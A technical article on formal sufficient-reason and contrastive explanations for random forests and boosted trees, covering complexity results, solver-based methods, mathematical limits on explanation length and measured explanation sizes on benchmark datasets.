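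Finding a smallest sufficient reason is even harder. The program has to find a set of at most k conditions such that every input that satisfies them gets the same class. One call to a SAT solver can test one candidate set, but there may be exponentially many candidates. Audemard and colleagues tried to find smallest sufficient reasons on 15 datasets, with 250 instances each and a limit of 600 seconds per instance. They found one for only 10 instances, all from the COMPAS dataset.

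Their paper also gives a proof that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) report a technical gap in that proof and give a new one that starts from a different problem about short implicants, so the result stands.

### Running times

These are worst-case results, and forests learned from data turn out to be much easier. Izza and Marques-Silva trained forests of 100 trees on 32 datasets, with 4 to 64 features, 2 to 26 classes and a tree depth of 3 to 8. On a laptop with a dual-core processor, their program found a sufficient reason in less than a second on average for 29 of the datasets. The exceptions were these:

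| Dataset | Features | Classes | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karhunen (handwritten digits) | 64 | 10 | 2.78 s | 14.64 s |
| Letter (printed letters) | 16 | 26 | 1.61 s | 6.91 s |
| Vowel (spoken vowels) | 13 | 11 | 1.15 s | 4.52 s |

All three have ten or more classes, and the researchers attribute the longest times to the number of classes. The number of features also matters because the program treats each feature as one removable item and makes one call for each. On Sonar, which has 60 features and two classes, it made 60 calls per instance but took only 0.09 seconds on average.

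The researchers also ran Anchors on the same forests. Their program was faster on 8,438 of 8,746 instances, and Anchors took about 14 times as long on average. They compared only speed, since Anchors isn't designed to guarantee the prediction. For people who have access to the trees and want any one sufficient reason, the result removes a common argument for heuristic explainers, that exact ones must be too slow. The COMPAS result is a better guide for people who want the smallest sufficient reason.

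### Averages, weights and boosted trees

The formula counts votes, whereas scikit-learn's forests average probabilities by default, so the two methods can give different predictions. Suppose three trees give "yes" probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10. "Yes" wins the vote two to one, but its average probability is 0.37, so scikit-learn predicts "no".

Boosted trees, such as those built with the XGBoost library, are trained in sequence and also add up numbers. Each leaf carries a positive or negative weight, and the sign of the total decides between two classes. To explain such a model, a program has to replace the vote count with a constraint on a sum. Researchers have used solvers that handle arithmetic directly, including SMT solvers, which combine logic with arithmetic, and mixed-integer linear programming solvers. Izza and Marques-Silva first wrote an SMT encoding for random forests too,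 but it performed about as well as earlier work on boosted trees. The large gain in speed came from switching to pure logic, which was possible because votes are simple to count.

Bassan and colleagues also list MaxSAT among the methods for tree ensembles. MaxSAT solvers, which work with hard and soft constraints, are also used to find smallest reasons for single trees. With the leaf weights attached to the soft constraints, a solver can search for the input that satisfies the fixed conditions and moves the total furthest towards the other class. If the prediction is unchanged for this input, the fixed conditions guarantee it.

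A cheaper test looks at each tree on its own. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, use an example with three boosted trees. The instance reaches leaves with weights of 600, 500 and 400, so the total is 1,500 and the prediction is positive. With no conditions fixed, the lowest leaves in the three trees have weights of −500, −400 and −200, which add up to −1,100. Fixing the instance's answers at the roots of the first two trees raises their lowest reachable weights to 100 and 500. The sum is then

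100 + 500 − 200 = 400,

which is positive, so these two conditions guarantee the prediction. Neither does so by this test alone. The test is safe because no input can give a total below the sum of the lowest weights. It can also be too strict, because the lowest leaves in different trees may require contradictory inputs. An explanation found in this way can therefore contain conditions that an exact check would remove.

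### What happens with fewer or smaller trees

The hardness proofs allow forests of unlimited size. Bassan and colleagues examined the number of trees and the size of each tree separately. Limiting only the size of each tree leaves the problem hard, because it is hard to decide whether a formula in disjunctive form is always true even when each term has three conditions. The conversion from formulas to forests turns each of these terms into a tree with just three tests.

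Limiting the number of trees does help, because a program can merge them into one. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* describes a construction that attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third tree to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each path in the merged tree passes through one leaf of every original tree, and the program labels the end of the path with the majority of those leaves' outputs. The trees in the heart-disease forest have 3, 3 and 4 leaves, so the merged tree has at most 36 leaves. The fast methods for single trees then apply, including the one that drops conditions until no more can be removed.

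If k trees have at most m leaves each, the merged tree has at most mᵏ leaves. For any fixed k, this bound grows polynomially with m, but it quickly becomes too large to be practical. For ten trees with 32 leaves each, it is already about 10¹⁵. The paper also shows that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can remove the number of trees from the exponent in general. If the number of trees and the number of leaves per tree are both limited, the exponential part of the running time depends only on those two limits and not on the number of features, even when finding the smallest sufficient reason. If only the number of trees is limited, finding the smallest reason remains NP-hard, as it is for one tree, but a program can find it by listing the contrastive explanations and then solving a single hitting-set problem.

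Barceló and colleagues showed that the smallest reason for a single perceptron is easy to find. But Bassan and colleagues prove that for an ensemble of just two linear models, even checking whether a set of conditions guarantees the prediction is coNP-complete.

Bassan and colleagues conclude from these results that an ensemble with fewer but deeper trees takes less computation to explain than one with many shallow trees. This is true if the total number of leaves stays the same. For example, with 800 leaves in total, four trees of 200 leaves give a merged tree with at most 1.6 billion leaves, while a hundred trees of 8 leaves give up to 8¹⁰⁰. But a full tree of depth d has 2ᵈ leaves, so merging k of them gives up to 2ᵈᵏ leaves. Halving the number of trees while doubling their depth doesn't change this limit, so 50 full trees of depth 6 have the same limit as 100 of depth 3.

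The advice is based on worst cases, but in practice SAT solvers usually explain a forest of a hundred trees in under a second. Removing trees may also reduce accuracy. Izza and Marques-Silva tried between 30 and 200 trees and chose 100 because those forests were the most accurate.

The sufficient reasons for a prediction depend only on the function that the model computes, while the time needed to find them also depends on how the model represents that function. Merging a forest into one tree can make the search faster, but the tree has exactly the same sufficient reasons, so the explanations are no shorter. A short explanation can also be hard to verify. A forest that always outputs 1 has the shortest possible explanation, the empty set, but confirming that such an explanation is correct is coNP-complete in general. The direct reason takes only one run through the trees to compute, but it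 can contain many unnecessary conditions. The advice to use fewer, deeper trees is therefore meant to reduce computing time, and following it may not shorten the explanations.

### Answer sets and circuits

Takemura and colleagues replaced the SAT formula with answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and constraints and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. Their rules describe which leaf each tree reaches after some conditions change and count the trees whose output has changed. A second program finds a sufficient reason by extracting a minimal set of conditions that must stay fixed, much like the MUS extraction above. The approach is attractive mainly because users can add preferences about explanations as further rules.

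They compared their method with PyXAI, which uses SAT-based methods, on 20 datasets with 100 instances each. Each forest had 100 trees of depth at most 6, and each task had a 100-second limit. The table shows the share of tasks that each method completed. It also covers majoritary reasons, which are subset-minimal sets of conditions that force more than half of the trees to vote for the predicted class.

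| Task | PyXAI | Answer sets |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient reason | 100% | 57.7% |
| One contrastive explanation | 60.8% | 100% |
| All contrastive explanations | 42.6% | 6.4% |
| One majoritary reason | 100% | 98.7% |
| All majoritary reasons | 0.4% | 6.4% |

For finding a single sufficient reason, the SAT approach is clearly better. It succeeded on every instance, which agrees with the short running times that Izza and Marques-Silva measured. Takemura and colleagues say their own method is weaker here because the solver has to write out the rules for all possible combinations of values before it starts, which can use an exponential amount of memory, and because the search needs two separate systems. Answer sets did better at finding one contrastive explanation and at listing all majoritary reasons, although 6.4% is still a low rate.

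Ji and Darwiche do most of the work before any instance arrives. They convert each tree into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates that gives 1 for the inputs in a certain class. They then feed these circuits into a sorting network, which consists of many small comparators. A comparator takes two true-or-false values and puts out their "or" followed by their "and", so that a true value always comes before a false one. After enough comparators, all the true values are at the front. With eight trees, the fourth output is true exactly when at least four trees vote for the class. (With two classes, an input with a four-four tie belongs to both.)

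The result is a circuit over the features alone, without the extra variables that a SAT encoding needs for counting. Building it took at most about 7 seconds for forests of up to 100 trees with a depth of 4, and at most 324 seconds for forests of 1,000 trees. Explanations are still not easy to find from this circuit, so Ji and Darwiche build the same function from decision graphs, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin. They ensure that no path tests for a value that an earlier test has excluded. A program can then use these graphs to compute the complete reason for any prediction in time proportional to their size, and then list all the sufficient reasons.

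This second form takes far longer to build. The average time per class ranged from half a second to 3,155 seconds, the longest being for a forest of 25 trees trained on wine data. The forests had at least 50 trees for 12 of the 19 datasets, and only 9 for one of the others. Building this form makes sense for someone who wants every reason for many predictions, but a SAT solver is the better choice for a single reason.

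Once the graphs were built, listing all the sufficient reasons took less than a second per instance on average for 15 of the 19 datasets. On 13 datasets, an instance had fewer than ten sufficient reasons on average. Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements with 34 features, had the most, with an average of 761 per instance for a forest of only 16 trees. Listing them took 77 seconds.

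## Mathematical reasons why explanations grow

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) lists explanation size among the most visible limitations of explanations with a formal guarantee. Random forests add to the problem because they predict by majority vote. An explanation that guarantees a forest's prediction usually has to guarantee the outputs of enough trees to form a majority, rather than the output of a single tree, and each of those trees may require its own conditions.

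### The cost of a majority

A set of conditions forces a tree if the tree outputs the predicted class for every input that meets them. Forcing more than half of the trees guarantees the forest's prediction, as Audemard and colleagues point out. The reverse does not hold for every forest, but it does hold if no two trees test the same feature. Take a forest of this kind with two classes and an odd number of trees, m, so that (m + 1)/2 trees make a majority. The proof has three steps:

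1. Suppose that some of the instance's conditions force fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees. Each of the remaining trees outputs the other class for at least one choice of values for its free features.
2. Since the trees share no features, a single input can combine all these choices and still meet the fixed conditions.
3. On this input, at least (m + 1)/2 trees output the other class, which wins the vote. The fixed conditions therefore do not guarantee the prediction.

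A sufficient reason forces exactly (m + 1)/2 trees. If it forced more, removing its conditions on one of them would still leave a majority. It has no conditions on the trees that it does not force, because these would contribute nothing. On each tree that it does force, its conditions form a sufficient reason for that tree's output, since a condition that the tree can do without is unnecessary for the forest too. So if every sufficient reason for a single tree has c conditions, every sufficient reason for the forest has

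c × (m + 1)/2

conditions. With c = 3, this gives:

| Trees | Trees to force | Conditions in every sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 25 | 13 | 39 |
| 101 | 51 | 153 |

The explanation grows in proportion to the number of trees, although no single tree becomes harder to explain and none of the 153 conditions can be dropped. This case is idealised, because trees in a real forest learn from the same data and use many of the same features. With 13 features, at most four trees can each test three features that no other tree uses.

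The same quantity appears in the theory of Boolean functions, where a certificate for an input is a set of its bits that fixes the function's output. The certificate complexity at that input is the size of the smallest certificate. For yes-or-no features, this is the length of a smallest sufficient reason. Köhler-Schindler and Steif (2024), in *A study of distributional complexity measures for Boolean functions*, call certificates "witnesses" and state that for the majority function on n bits, with n odd, the smallest witness for every input contains exactly (n + 1)/2 bits. They also describe majorities of majorities, and a small example can be checked by hand. Suppose nine features are divided into three groups of three, one tree computes the majority in each group, and the three trees vote. Two equal values in a group determine its tree's output, and two agreeing trees determine the vote,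 so the smallest sufficient reason for every instance contains exactly four of the nine features.

The trees need not be equally hard to explain. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) proved in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* that when a function's inputs are the outputs of other functions on separate variables, one can always build a smallest certificate for the whole from certificates for the parts. A forest whose trees share no features is a function of this kind, with a majority vote combining the trees' outputs.

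The high cost comes from the voting rule as well as the number of trees. Suppose that each of 101 trees has six features of its own and outputs 1 only if all six are 1. The table compares the vote with a rule that outputs 1 if any tree does, and gives the length of a smallest sufficient reason:

| Rule | Every feature is 1 | Every feature is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "or" | 6 | 101 |
| majority vote | 306 | 51 |

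Köhler-Schindler and Steif give a general upper limit for such combinations, which is the product of the worst cases for the rule and for a single tree. For "or", the product is 101 × 6 = 606, far above the true maximum of 101. An explanation has to settle all 101 trees only if every tree outputs 0, and settling a tree that outputs 0 takes only one condition. For a majority vote, an explanation has to settle 51 trees whichever class wins, so the product of 51 × 6 = 306 is also the true maximum.

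### Upper limits for real forests

If trees share features, the proof no longer gives an exact length, but it is still possible to limit the length from above. Take any (m + 1)/2 trees that vote for the predicted class and collect the conditions on their paths. These conditions force all the chosen trees, so they guarantee the prediction. Removing conditions until no more can go leaves a sufficient reason inside this set. If no path has more than d conditions, a smallest sufficient reason therefore has at most

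d × (m + 1)/2

conditions. The direct reason can be almost twice as long, because it includes the paths of all the winning trees, and there may be m of them.

The limit on explanation length is 153 conditions for 101 trees of depth 3 and 156 for 51 trees of depth 6. Bassan and colleagues favour fewer, deeper trees because these can make explanations easier to compute, but this exchange of trees for depth hardly changes the limit.

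The limit applies only to a smallest sufficient reason, as the selector tree showed for m = 1. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) note that a classifier with d features can have one implicant of size 1 and also prime implicants of size d − 1. An example is the classifier that outputs 1 when x₁ is 1 or when x₂ to x_d are all 1. If every feature of the instance is 1, then {x₁} is a sufficient reason, and so is the set of all the other features.

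The number of distinct tests in the forest also limits the length of every sufficient reason, because each test has only one answer for a given instance. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are at most 20 distinct tests. Every sufficient reason for a forest of 101 trees of depth 6 then has at most 20 conditions, although the limit from the paths is 306. Adding trees can't make explanations longer than the number of distinct tests.

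### Conditions and features

For numeric features, the maximum size of an explanation depends on what one counts. Suppose a forest has three trees, which test whether a person is over 20, over 30 and over 40 respectively. All three output "yes" for a 50-year-old. If a program treats the tests as unrelated, it has to fix two of them to guarantee a majority. If it has a domain theory by which anyone over 30 is also over 20, then "over 30" is enough. If it fixes whole features instead of conditions, the explanation is "age is 50".

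When 101 trees test the same feature, each with a different threshold, a program that ignores the links between the thresholds gives an explanation with 51 conditions. No two trees share a condition, so the voting proof applies in full. If the program uses the links, the explanation has one condition, and if it counts features, the explanation has one feature.

The number of features in an explanation therefore can't exceed the number in the data, but the number of conditions can keep growing as new trees add thresholds. New trees tend to add them because each is trained on a different sample and may split the same feature at a slightly different point. One of the forests in Ji and Darwiche's experiments, trained on banknote data, has 100 trees with 1,996 nodes between them but only four features, so an explanation of its predictions can include at most four features. If the program ignores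 the links between thresholds on the same feature, an explanation can have as many conditions as there are distinct thresholds. If it uses those links, the limit is eight conditions, because only the tightest lower and upper bounds on each feature can matter.

Audemard and colleagues count conditions, which their learning program creates when it sets thresholds for numeric features. One of their forests, which predicts whether students find a job, has 25 trees with a maximum depth of 8. A majority is 13 trees, so the limit from the paths is 8 × 13 = 104 conditions. Izza and Marques-Silva's program counts features, and these data have only 13, so it could never return more than 13 items. A difference in length between the two groups' results may therefore come only from what they count.

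### What depth adds

Deeper trees have longer paths, which raises the limit of d(m + 1)/2. They can also contain more tests. A full tree of depth 3 has 7 tests and one of depth 8 has 255, so 25 trees of depth 8 can have up to 6,375 tests in total. In the experiments for *ReasonX*, the number of leaves in trees trained on a whole dataset grew exponentially with the maximum depth.

The amount of training data can limit this growth. A learning program splits a node only if some training data go down each branch, so a tree can't have more leaves than there are rows in its training data. The job data describe 215 students, and Audemard and colleagues trained on nine tenths of them at a time. Each tree therefore had fewer than 200 leaves, too few for 255 tests.

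Deep trees can, but need not, have long explanations. The worst case is a parity tree, which outputs 1 if an odd number of features are 1. With six features, every path has six conditions, and all six are necessary for every instance because changing any one feature changes the output. A forest of 101 such trees that share no features requires 51 × 6 = 306 conditions for every prediction, the maximum for 101 trees of depth 6.

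An "and" tree with six features has the same depth as the parity tree. But as in the "or" chain described earlier, a long path can have a short explanation, because a single 0 guarantees the output 0 wherever it comes on the path. An explanation needs all six conditions only when the output is 1, which happens for one of the 64 possible inputs. Köhler-Schindler and Steif give formulas for the average path length and the average size of the smallest sufficient reason. If all inputs are equally likely, these averages are about 1.97 and 69/64 (about 1.08) conditions for the "and" tree. For the parity tree, both are 6.

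A forest's maximum depth is therefore a poor guide to the length of its explanations. That length depends on how many tests on a path still matter once the others are fixed. It also depends on the predicted class. For example, explaining a positive prediction of the "and" tree takes six times as many conditions as explaining a negative one.

### Shared conditions

When trees use the same conditions, one condition in an explanation can apply to several trees. In the extreme case, all 101 trees are identical, so the forest computes the same function as one tree. If explaining that tree's prediction requires three conditions, explaining the forest's prediction also requires three.

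Between this case and that of completely separate trees, the length changes steadily. Suppose that each of the 101 trees outputs "yes" only if three conditions hold, that the instance meets all of them, and that some of the three are common to all the trees. If a common condition is free, an input that violates it makes every tree output "no", so every sufficient reason contains all the common conditions. Once they are fixed, what remains of the trees is separate, and the explanation still has to force 51 of them:

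| Conditions common to all trees | Other conditions per tree | Conditions in every sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 153 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 + 51 × 2 = 103 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 + 51 × 1 = 53 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

If 51 trees share a condition, the explanation includes it once instead of 51 times, which makes it 50 conditions shorter. But as long as each tree has at least one condition of its own, the explanation's length still grows in proportion to the number of trees.

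Shared features can also make it unnecessary to force any particular majority of trees, as in the orchid forest. Audemard and colleagues use a more extreme case in one of their proofs. Its smallest version consists of a parity tree, a second tree that always gives the opposite output, and a single leaf that always outputs 1. Exactly one of the first two trees outputs 1 for any input, so the forest always outputs 1 by two votes to one, and the only sufficient reason is the empty set. Forcing the outputs of two particular trees would require fixing every feature, because at least one of them would be the parity tree or its opposite.

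Random forests limit such overlap by design. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) notes that the random sampling is meant to keep the trees uncorrelated. Each tree therefore tends to have its own conditions, so an explanation must fix more features to guarantee the prediction. Some overlap usually remains because all the trees learn the same task, and a feature that predicts the class well is useful to many of them.

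Trees can always agree on real data without sharing conditions. One tree might test a person's income and another the rent they pay. If people with high incomes also pay high rents, the two trees' votes correlate strongly. However, a logical guarantee also covers people with high incomes and low rents, so fixing the income does not fix the vote of the tree that tests rent. Correlation between trees shortens an explanation only to the extent that it comes from shared conditions or from links that the program has been given.

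### The margin of the vote

The majority function requires an explanation to force (m + 1)/2 trees for every input, whether the vote is unanimous or close. If 101 trees without shared features all vote for a class, an explanation still has to force 51 of them, because the prediction stays the same if the other 50 change their votes but would change if 51 did. A wide margin does help by giving more choice about which trees to force.

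Suppose that five trees without shared features all vote for the predicted class and that each has a single sufficient reason, with 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 conditions. An explanation has to force three of them. There are ten ways to choose three trees, and each gives a sufficient reason for the forest:

| Conditions on the three forced trees | Length | Number of such reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 1 |
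| 1, 1, 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 5 or 1, 2, 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 11 | 1 |

All ten are subset-minimal, but the longest has almost three times as many conditions as the shortest. If only the trees that contribute 2, 4 and 5 conditions had voted for the class, there would be no choice of trees, and the only sufficient reason would have 11 conditions.

A program that tries to remove conditions in random order finds a reason with 6.1 conditions on average here, compared with 7.8 for a random pick from the ten reasons. Once the program removes one condition from a tree, that tree is no longer forced, so all its other conditions can go too. A tree with five conditions is more likely to lose one early than a tree with only one, so the program tends to drop the trees with more conditions first. It finds the reason with four conditions in about 36% of orders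 and the one with eleven in about 1%.

The margin has a much stronger effect on contrastive explanations. Suppose 101 trees each test a single feature that no other tree tests. The next table shows how many trees must switch to flip the prediction, and how many groups of that size one can form without using any tree twice. The group counts follow from a formula in Köhler-Schindler and Steif's paper.

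| Votes for the predicted class | Trees that have to switch | Separate groups that can flip it | Trees to force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 51 | 51 |
| 61 | 11 | 5 | 51 |
| 76 | 26 | 2 | 51 |
| 101 | 51 | 1 | 51 |

By the hitting-set theorem, every sufficient reason has at least as many conditions as there are disjoint groups of conditions whose change can flip the prediction. For a vote of 51 to 50, this lower limit equals the actual length, 51. For a unanimous vote it falls to 1, although the sufficient reason still has 51 conditions. So a prediction can be very hard to flip and still have only long explanations.

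A wide margin can, however, rule out the longest ones. Ji and Darwiche define the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of features that one has to change to flip it. Suppose that there are n features and the robustness is r. If fewer than r features are free, no change to them can flip the prediction, so the fixed features guarantee it. A set that leaves fewer than r − 1 features free can always lose another feature and still guarantee the prediction. No sufficient reason can therefore contain more than

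n − r + 1

features. With 101 single-test trees and a unanimous vote, this is 101 − 51 + 1 = 51, the exact length. If the vote is 51 to 50, the robustness is 1 and the formula gives 101, which rules out nothing.

### Every conceivable input

The voting proof relies on a worst-case input, on which every tree that can vote for the other class does. Such an input may be extremely rare. Suppose again that 101 trees test one feature each, that all of them vote for the predicted class, and that all inputs are equally likely. A full guarantee takes 51 conditions. If an explanation fixes only 20, the class keeps its majority as long as at least 31 of the other 81 trees vote for it. This happens for about 99% of the inputs that match the explanation, so the other 31 conditions are needed only to cover the remaining 1%.

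The difference can be even larger for a single tree. Blanc and colleagues remark that it is easy to construct cases where one condition gives the right class with 1% error, but a certificate without error must include every feature. One such classifier has 20 yes-or-no features and outputs 0 if x₁ is 0. If x₁ is 1, it outputs 1 unless exactly one of the other 19 features is 0. A tree with 191 tests can compute this.

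For the instance in which all features are 1, changing any single feature flips the output, so the only sufficient reason contains all 20 conditions. If x₁ = 1 is the only fixed condition, 19 of the 524,288 matching inputs (less than 0.004%) have a different output. Excluding those 19 inputs requires all 19 remaining conditions, so the explanation grows from one condition to 20.

In forests, the number of cases a guarantee must cover rises quickly with the number of trees. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, divided the input space into regions in which every input reaches the same leaf in each tree, so the forest's output is constant within each region. As with merged trees, T trees of L leaves each produce up to L^T regions, although many combinations of leaves have contradictory conditions.

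In random forests trained on several small datasets, the number of regions that remained was far below L^T, but it still grew exponentially and passed a million with just a handful of trees. The number of regions containing data can't exceed the number of data points. It reached that limit after a few trees, with nearly every such region holding a single point. Almost all the regions therefore contained no data.

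Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada sped up the search for small changes that lead to a desired prediction by looking only in regions that contain data. But a sufficient reason must also hold in the empty regions. If removing a condition would admit a single region with a different class, the condition has to stay, even if no data point is near that region. A domain theory can exclude empty regions that describe impossible inputs, but a guarantee for every possible input has to cover those that are merely unusual.

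Users may also want an explanation to guarantee the model's confidence as well as the class. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, studied this for boosted trees, in which the total of the leaf weights also indicates the model's confidence. In one example, two trees give an iris flower a total of −5, which means the model is about 99.3% confident that it is *Iris setosa*. An ordinary sufficient reason guarantees only that the total stays below zero, so it may also cover flowers for which the model's confidence is barely above 50%. The researchers therefore compute explanations that keep the confidence above a chosen level for every matching input.

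In a voting forest whose trees share no features, guaranteeing a larger majority would make explanations much longer. If forcing each tree's vote takes three conditions, guaranteeing at least 76 of 101 votes takes 228 conditions, compared with 153 for a bare majority. Chagas and colleagues found only a modest increase in length for their boosted trees. This is probably because boosted trees reuse features, so fixing one more feature can limit the outputs of several trees at once.

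## Measured explanation sizes on benchmark data

Researchers have tested parts of this theory on models learned from data. They counted the paths that contain unnecessary conditions in single trees and the features that a sufficient reason keeps in forests.

### Redundant paths in single trees

In 2020, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets and published figures for 30 of them. They used Interpretable AI's software for optimal trees, with a maximum depth of 6, and ITI (Incremental Tree Induction), which prunes its trees but still produced much deeper ones. They called a path redundant if at least one of its conditions could be removed and the rest would still guarantee the prediction.

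| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant paths, average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Share of the input space that redundant paths cover, average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| The same share, highest for any dataset | 89% | 98% |
| Unnecessary conditions on a redundant path, average | 25% | 27% |

The last row is the mean of the published figures for individual datasets. Between a third and a half of the paths could be shorter, but usually not by much. On a path with six conditions, a quarter of the conditions is only one or two.

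The 98% comes from ITI's trees for two datasets, junk email and heart scans. Seven of the heart-scan tree's eight paths are redundant. The published figures fit a tree whose only irredundant path has six conditions. If all the features are yes-or-no, that path covers 1/64 of the input space (about 1.6%), and the redundant paths cover the rest. On at least one redundant path, five of the six conditions are unnecessary, much as in the "or" chain described earlier.

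The calculation gives equal weight to every possible combination of feature values in the input space, but real emails and patients are not spread evenly over that space. A path with few tests also covers more of the space than a path with many, so a minority of paths can cover most of it. In ITI's tree for one set of handwritten digits, 25% of the paths are redundant but cover 86% of the space. Izza and colleagues conclude that the trees fail to give a succinct explanation for the vast majority of data instances, but that would follow only if real instances were distributed like the input space.

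The two programs' trees also allow a rough comparison by depth. ITI's tree was deeper than Interpretable AI's for 22 of the 30 datasets. Of these 22, it had a higher share of redundant paths for 16 and a lower share for 5. On a bank dataset, 5% of paths were redundant in the tree of depth 6 and 69% in the tree of depth 19. But depth is not the only influence. On one heart disease dataset, 87% of paths were redundant in ITI's tree, which had a depth of only 4, compared with 36% in the other program's tree of depth 6. Izza and colleagues add, without giving figures, that raising the depth limit of 6 would usually increase the share of redundant paths. Some of this increase would come from how redundancy is measured, because a longer path has more conditions that might be unnecessary and a single one is enough to make the path redundant.

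In a 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues list 24 decision trees that others had published in textbooks, surveys and articles. Every tree has at least one redundant path. Eight of them have only two tests and three paths, and one of those paths is redundant. The list is a selection, so it does not show how common redundancy is in textbooks generally. They also checked six trees from programs that search for optimal trees and found that between 28% and 75% of the paths were redundant.

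The paper's largest gaps between path length and the size of sufficient reasons come from deep trees. One path in a tree for thyroid data has 40 tests, while its sufficient reasons have 5 or 6 features. The paper describes gaps of this kind as more than sevenfold. But the thyroid data have only 21 features, so the path must test some of them repeatedly. It can therefore use at most about four times as many distinct features as a sufficient reason.

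The 2022 paper has other faults. Its table for ITI repeats the rows for Interpretable AI, so the ITI figures above come from the 2020 paper. The overall averages are identical in both papers, although the number of datasets fell from 80 to 67, which suggests that the researchers carried the old averages over. For three of the two-test trees, the 2022 paper reports that a third of the conditions on the redundant path are unnecessary, which is impossible for a path with two conditions. None of this changes the main finding, since anyone can check the small trees by hand.

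### Sufficient reasons in forests of 100 trees

Izza and Marques-Silva published running times and solver calls for their forests, but not the sizes of the explanations. One can infer the sizes by counting the satisfiable calls, in which the solver finds an input with a different prediction. The program makes one call per feature and drops the feature from the explanation unless the call is satisfiable.

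If this reading is right, the two kinds of call should add up to the number of features, and for the datasets in the table they do, to within two. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives explanation sizes directly for 38 datasets. Its method first computes an ordinary sufficient reason and then widens the reason's values into ranges, such as a height between 1.75 and 1.84 metres instead of exactly 1.825. Widening doesn't change the number of features in the explanation, so the reported sizes also apply to the ordinary sufficient reasons.

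| Dataset | Features | Satisfiable calls, 2021 | Unsatisfiable calls, 2021 | Features kept, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karhunen | 64 | 35 | 29 | 34.8 |
| Sonar | 60 | 36 | 24 | 35.9 |
| Spambase | 57 | 18 | 37 | 18.9 |
| Texture | 40 | 23 | 17 | 22.8 |
| Ring | 20 | 11 | 9 | 9.6 |
| Vowel | 13 | 8 | 5 | 7.7 |

The close agreement supports the inference, but it is not an independent replication, because both papers probably used the same forests. The forests have the same number of nodes in both papers for almost every dataset.

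All the forests in the 2023 paper have 100 trees, with a maximum depth between 3 and 10. Grouping the 38 datasets by their number of features gives a simple pattern:

| Features in the data | Datasets | Features in a sufficient reason, average | Range | Share of features kept, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 10 | 13 | 3.1 | 1.0 to 6.3 | 44% |
| 12 to 22 | 13 | 7.8 | 1.7 to 12.3 | 46% |
| 30 to 64 | 12 | 21.4 | 11.9 to 35.9 | 48% |

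On average, a sufficient reason contains a little under half of the features, whether the dataset has 5 features or 50. The highest share for any dataset is 63%. An explanation of this length is still readable for a loan decision based on 10 features, but for sonar readings with 60 features it lists 36 measurements.

Explanation sizes for individual datasets differ widely from the average. Three datasets have 21 features each, but their explanations contain 1.7, 9.6 and 12.3 features on average. The mofn-3-7-10 and magic datasets match on almost every quantity in the theory, with 10 features, two classes, 100 trees, a depth of 6 and roughly 9,000 nodes, yet their explanations average 3.0 and 6.3 features respectively. The size of a forest therefore does not determine the size of its explanations, which also depends on what the trees have learned, as in the earlier examples of the "and" and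 parity trees.

Waveform-21 and waveform-40 allow a nearly controlled comparison of the effect of the number of features, because they are two versions of the same dataset, the second with 19 extra features. Both forests have 100 trees of depth 5, about 6,235 nodes and an accuracy of 84%, but the average reason grows from 9.6 features on waveform-21 to 14.5 on waveform-40. A likely cause is the random selection of features during training, which makes some trees split on features of little use, so the trees share fewer conditions.

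### One tree compared with a hundred

Twelve datasets appear both in the 2020 figures for single trees and in the 2023 figures for forests, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds of model on the same problem. A single tree always has a sufficient reason no longer than the path, so its depth is an upper limit. For eight of the twelve datasets, the forest's average reason is longer than the longest path in Interpretable AI's tree. Six of the twelve show the range:

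| Dataset | Tree: longest path | Tree: accuracy | Forest: maximum depth | Forest: features in a reason, average | Forest: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters (DNA) | 1 | 90% | 3 | 25.0 | 90% |
| Spambase | 6 | 75% | 5 | 18.9 | 92% |
| Soybean | 6 | 88% | 5 | 15.6 | 87% |
| Mushroom | 6 | 100% | 4 | 9.2 | 97% |
| Recidivism | 6 | 61% | 10 | 7.9 | 61% |
| Lending | 6 | 73% | 5 | 2.2 | 75% |

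On the promoters data, a tree with a single test is as accurate as a forest whose explanations contain 25 features, but the dataset has only 106 rows, so both accuracies rest on very few test cases. On spambase, the longer explanations come with a large gain in accuracy. A forest's explanations can also be very short, as they are on lending.

This is the best evidence here that forests need longer explanations than trees, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of trees because the learning programs also differ. Interpretable AI's software builds its tree by choosing from all the features, while a random forest does not.

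### Varying the trees or the depth

A cleaner experiment would keep the data and instances fixed and change only the number of trees. This would be easy, since the first 25 trees of a forest of 100 are themselves a forest. Izza and Marques-Silva tried other forest sizes but published explanation data only for 100 trees. Neither their paper nor the 2023 one shows how explanations grow as trees are added.

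For depth, the 2023 figures allow a comparison across datasets:

| Maximum depth | Datasets | Share of features kept, average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 9 | 33% |
| 5 | 16 | 48% |
| 6 | 10 | 51% |
| 8 or 10 | 3 | 53% |

The share rises with depth and then levels off, as it would if deeper trees needed more features until few useful ones were left. But tree depth varied by dataset, and an easy problem may have both shallow trees and short explanations. The first group includes two datasets whose reasons contain fewer than two features on average. Without them, its share would be 40%.

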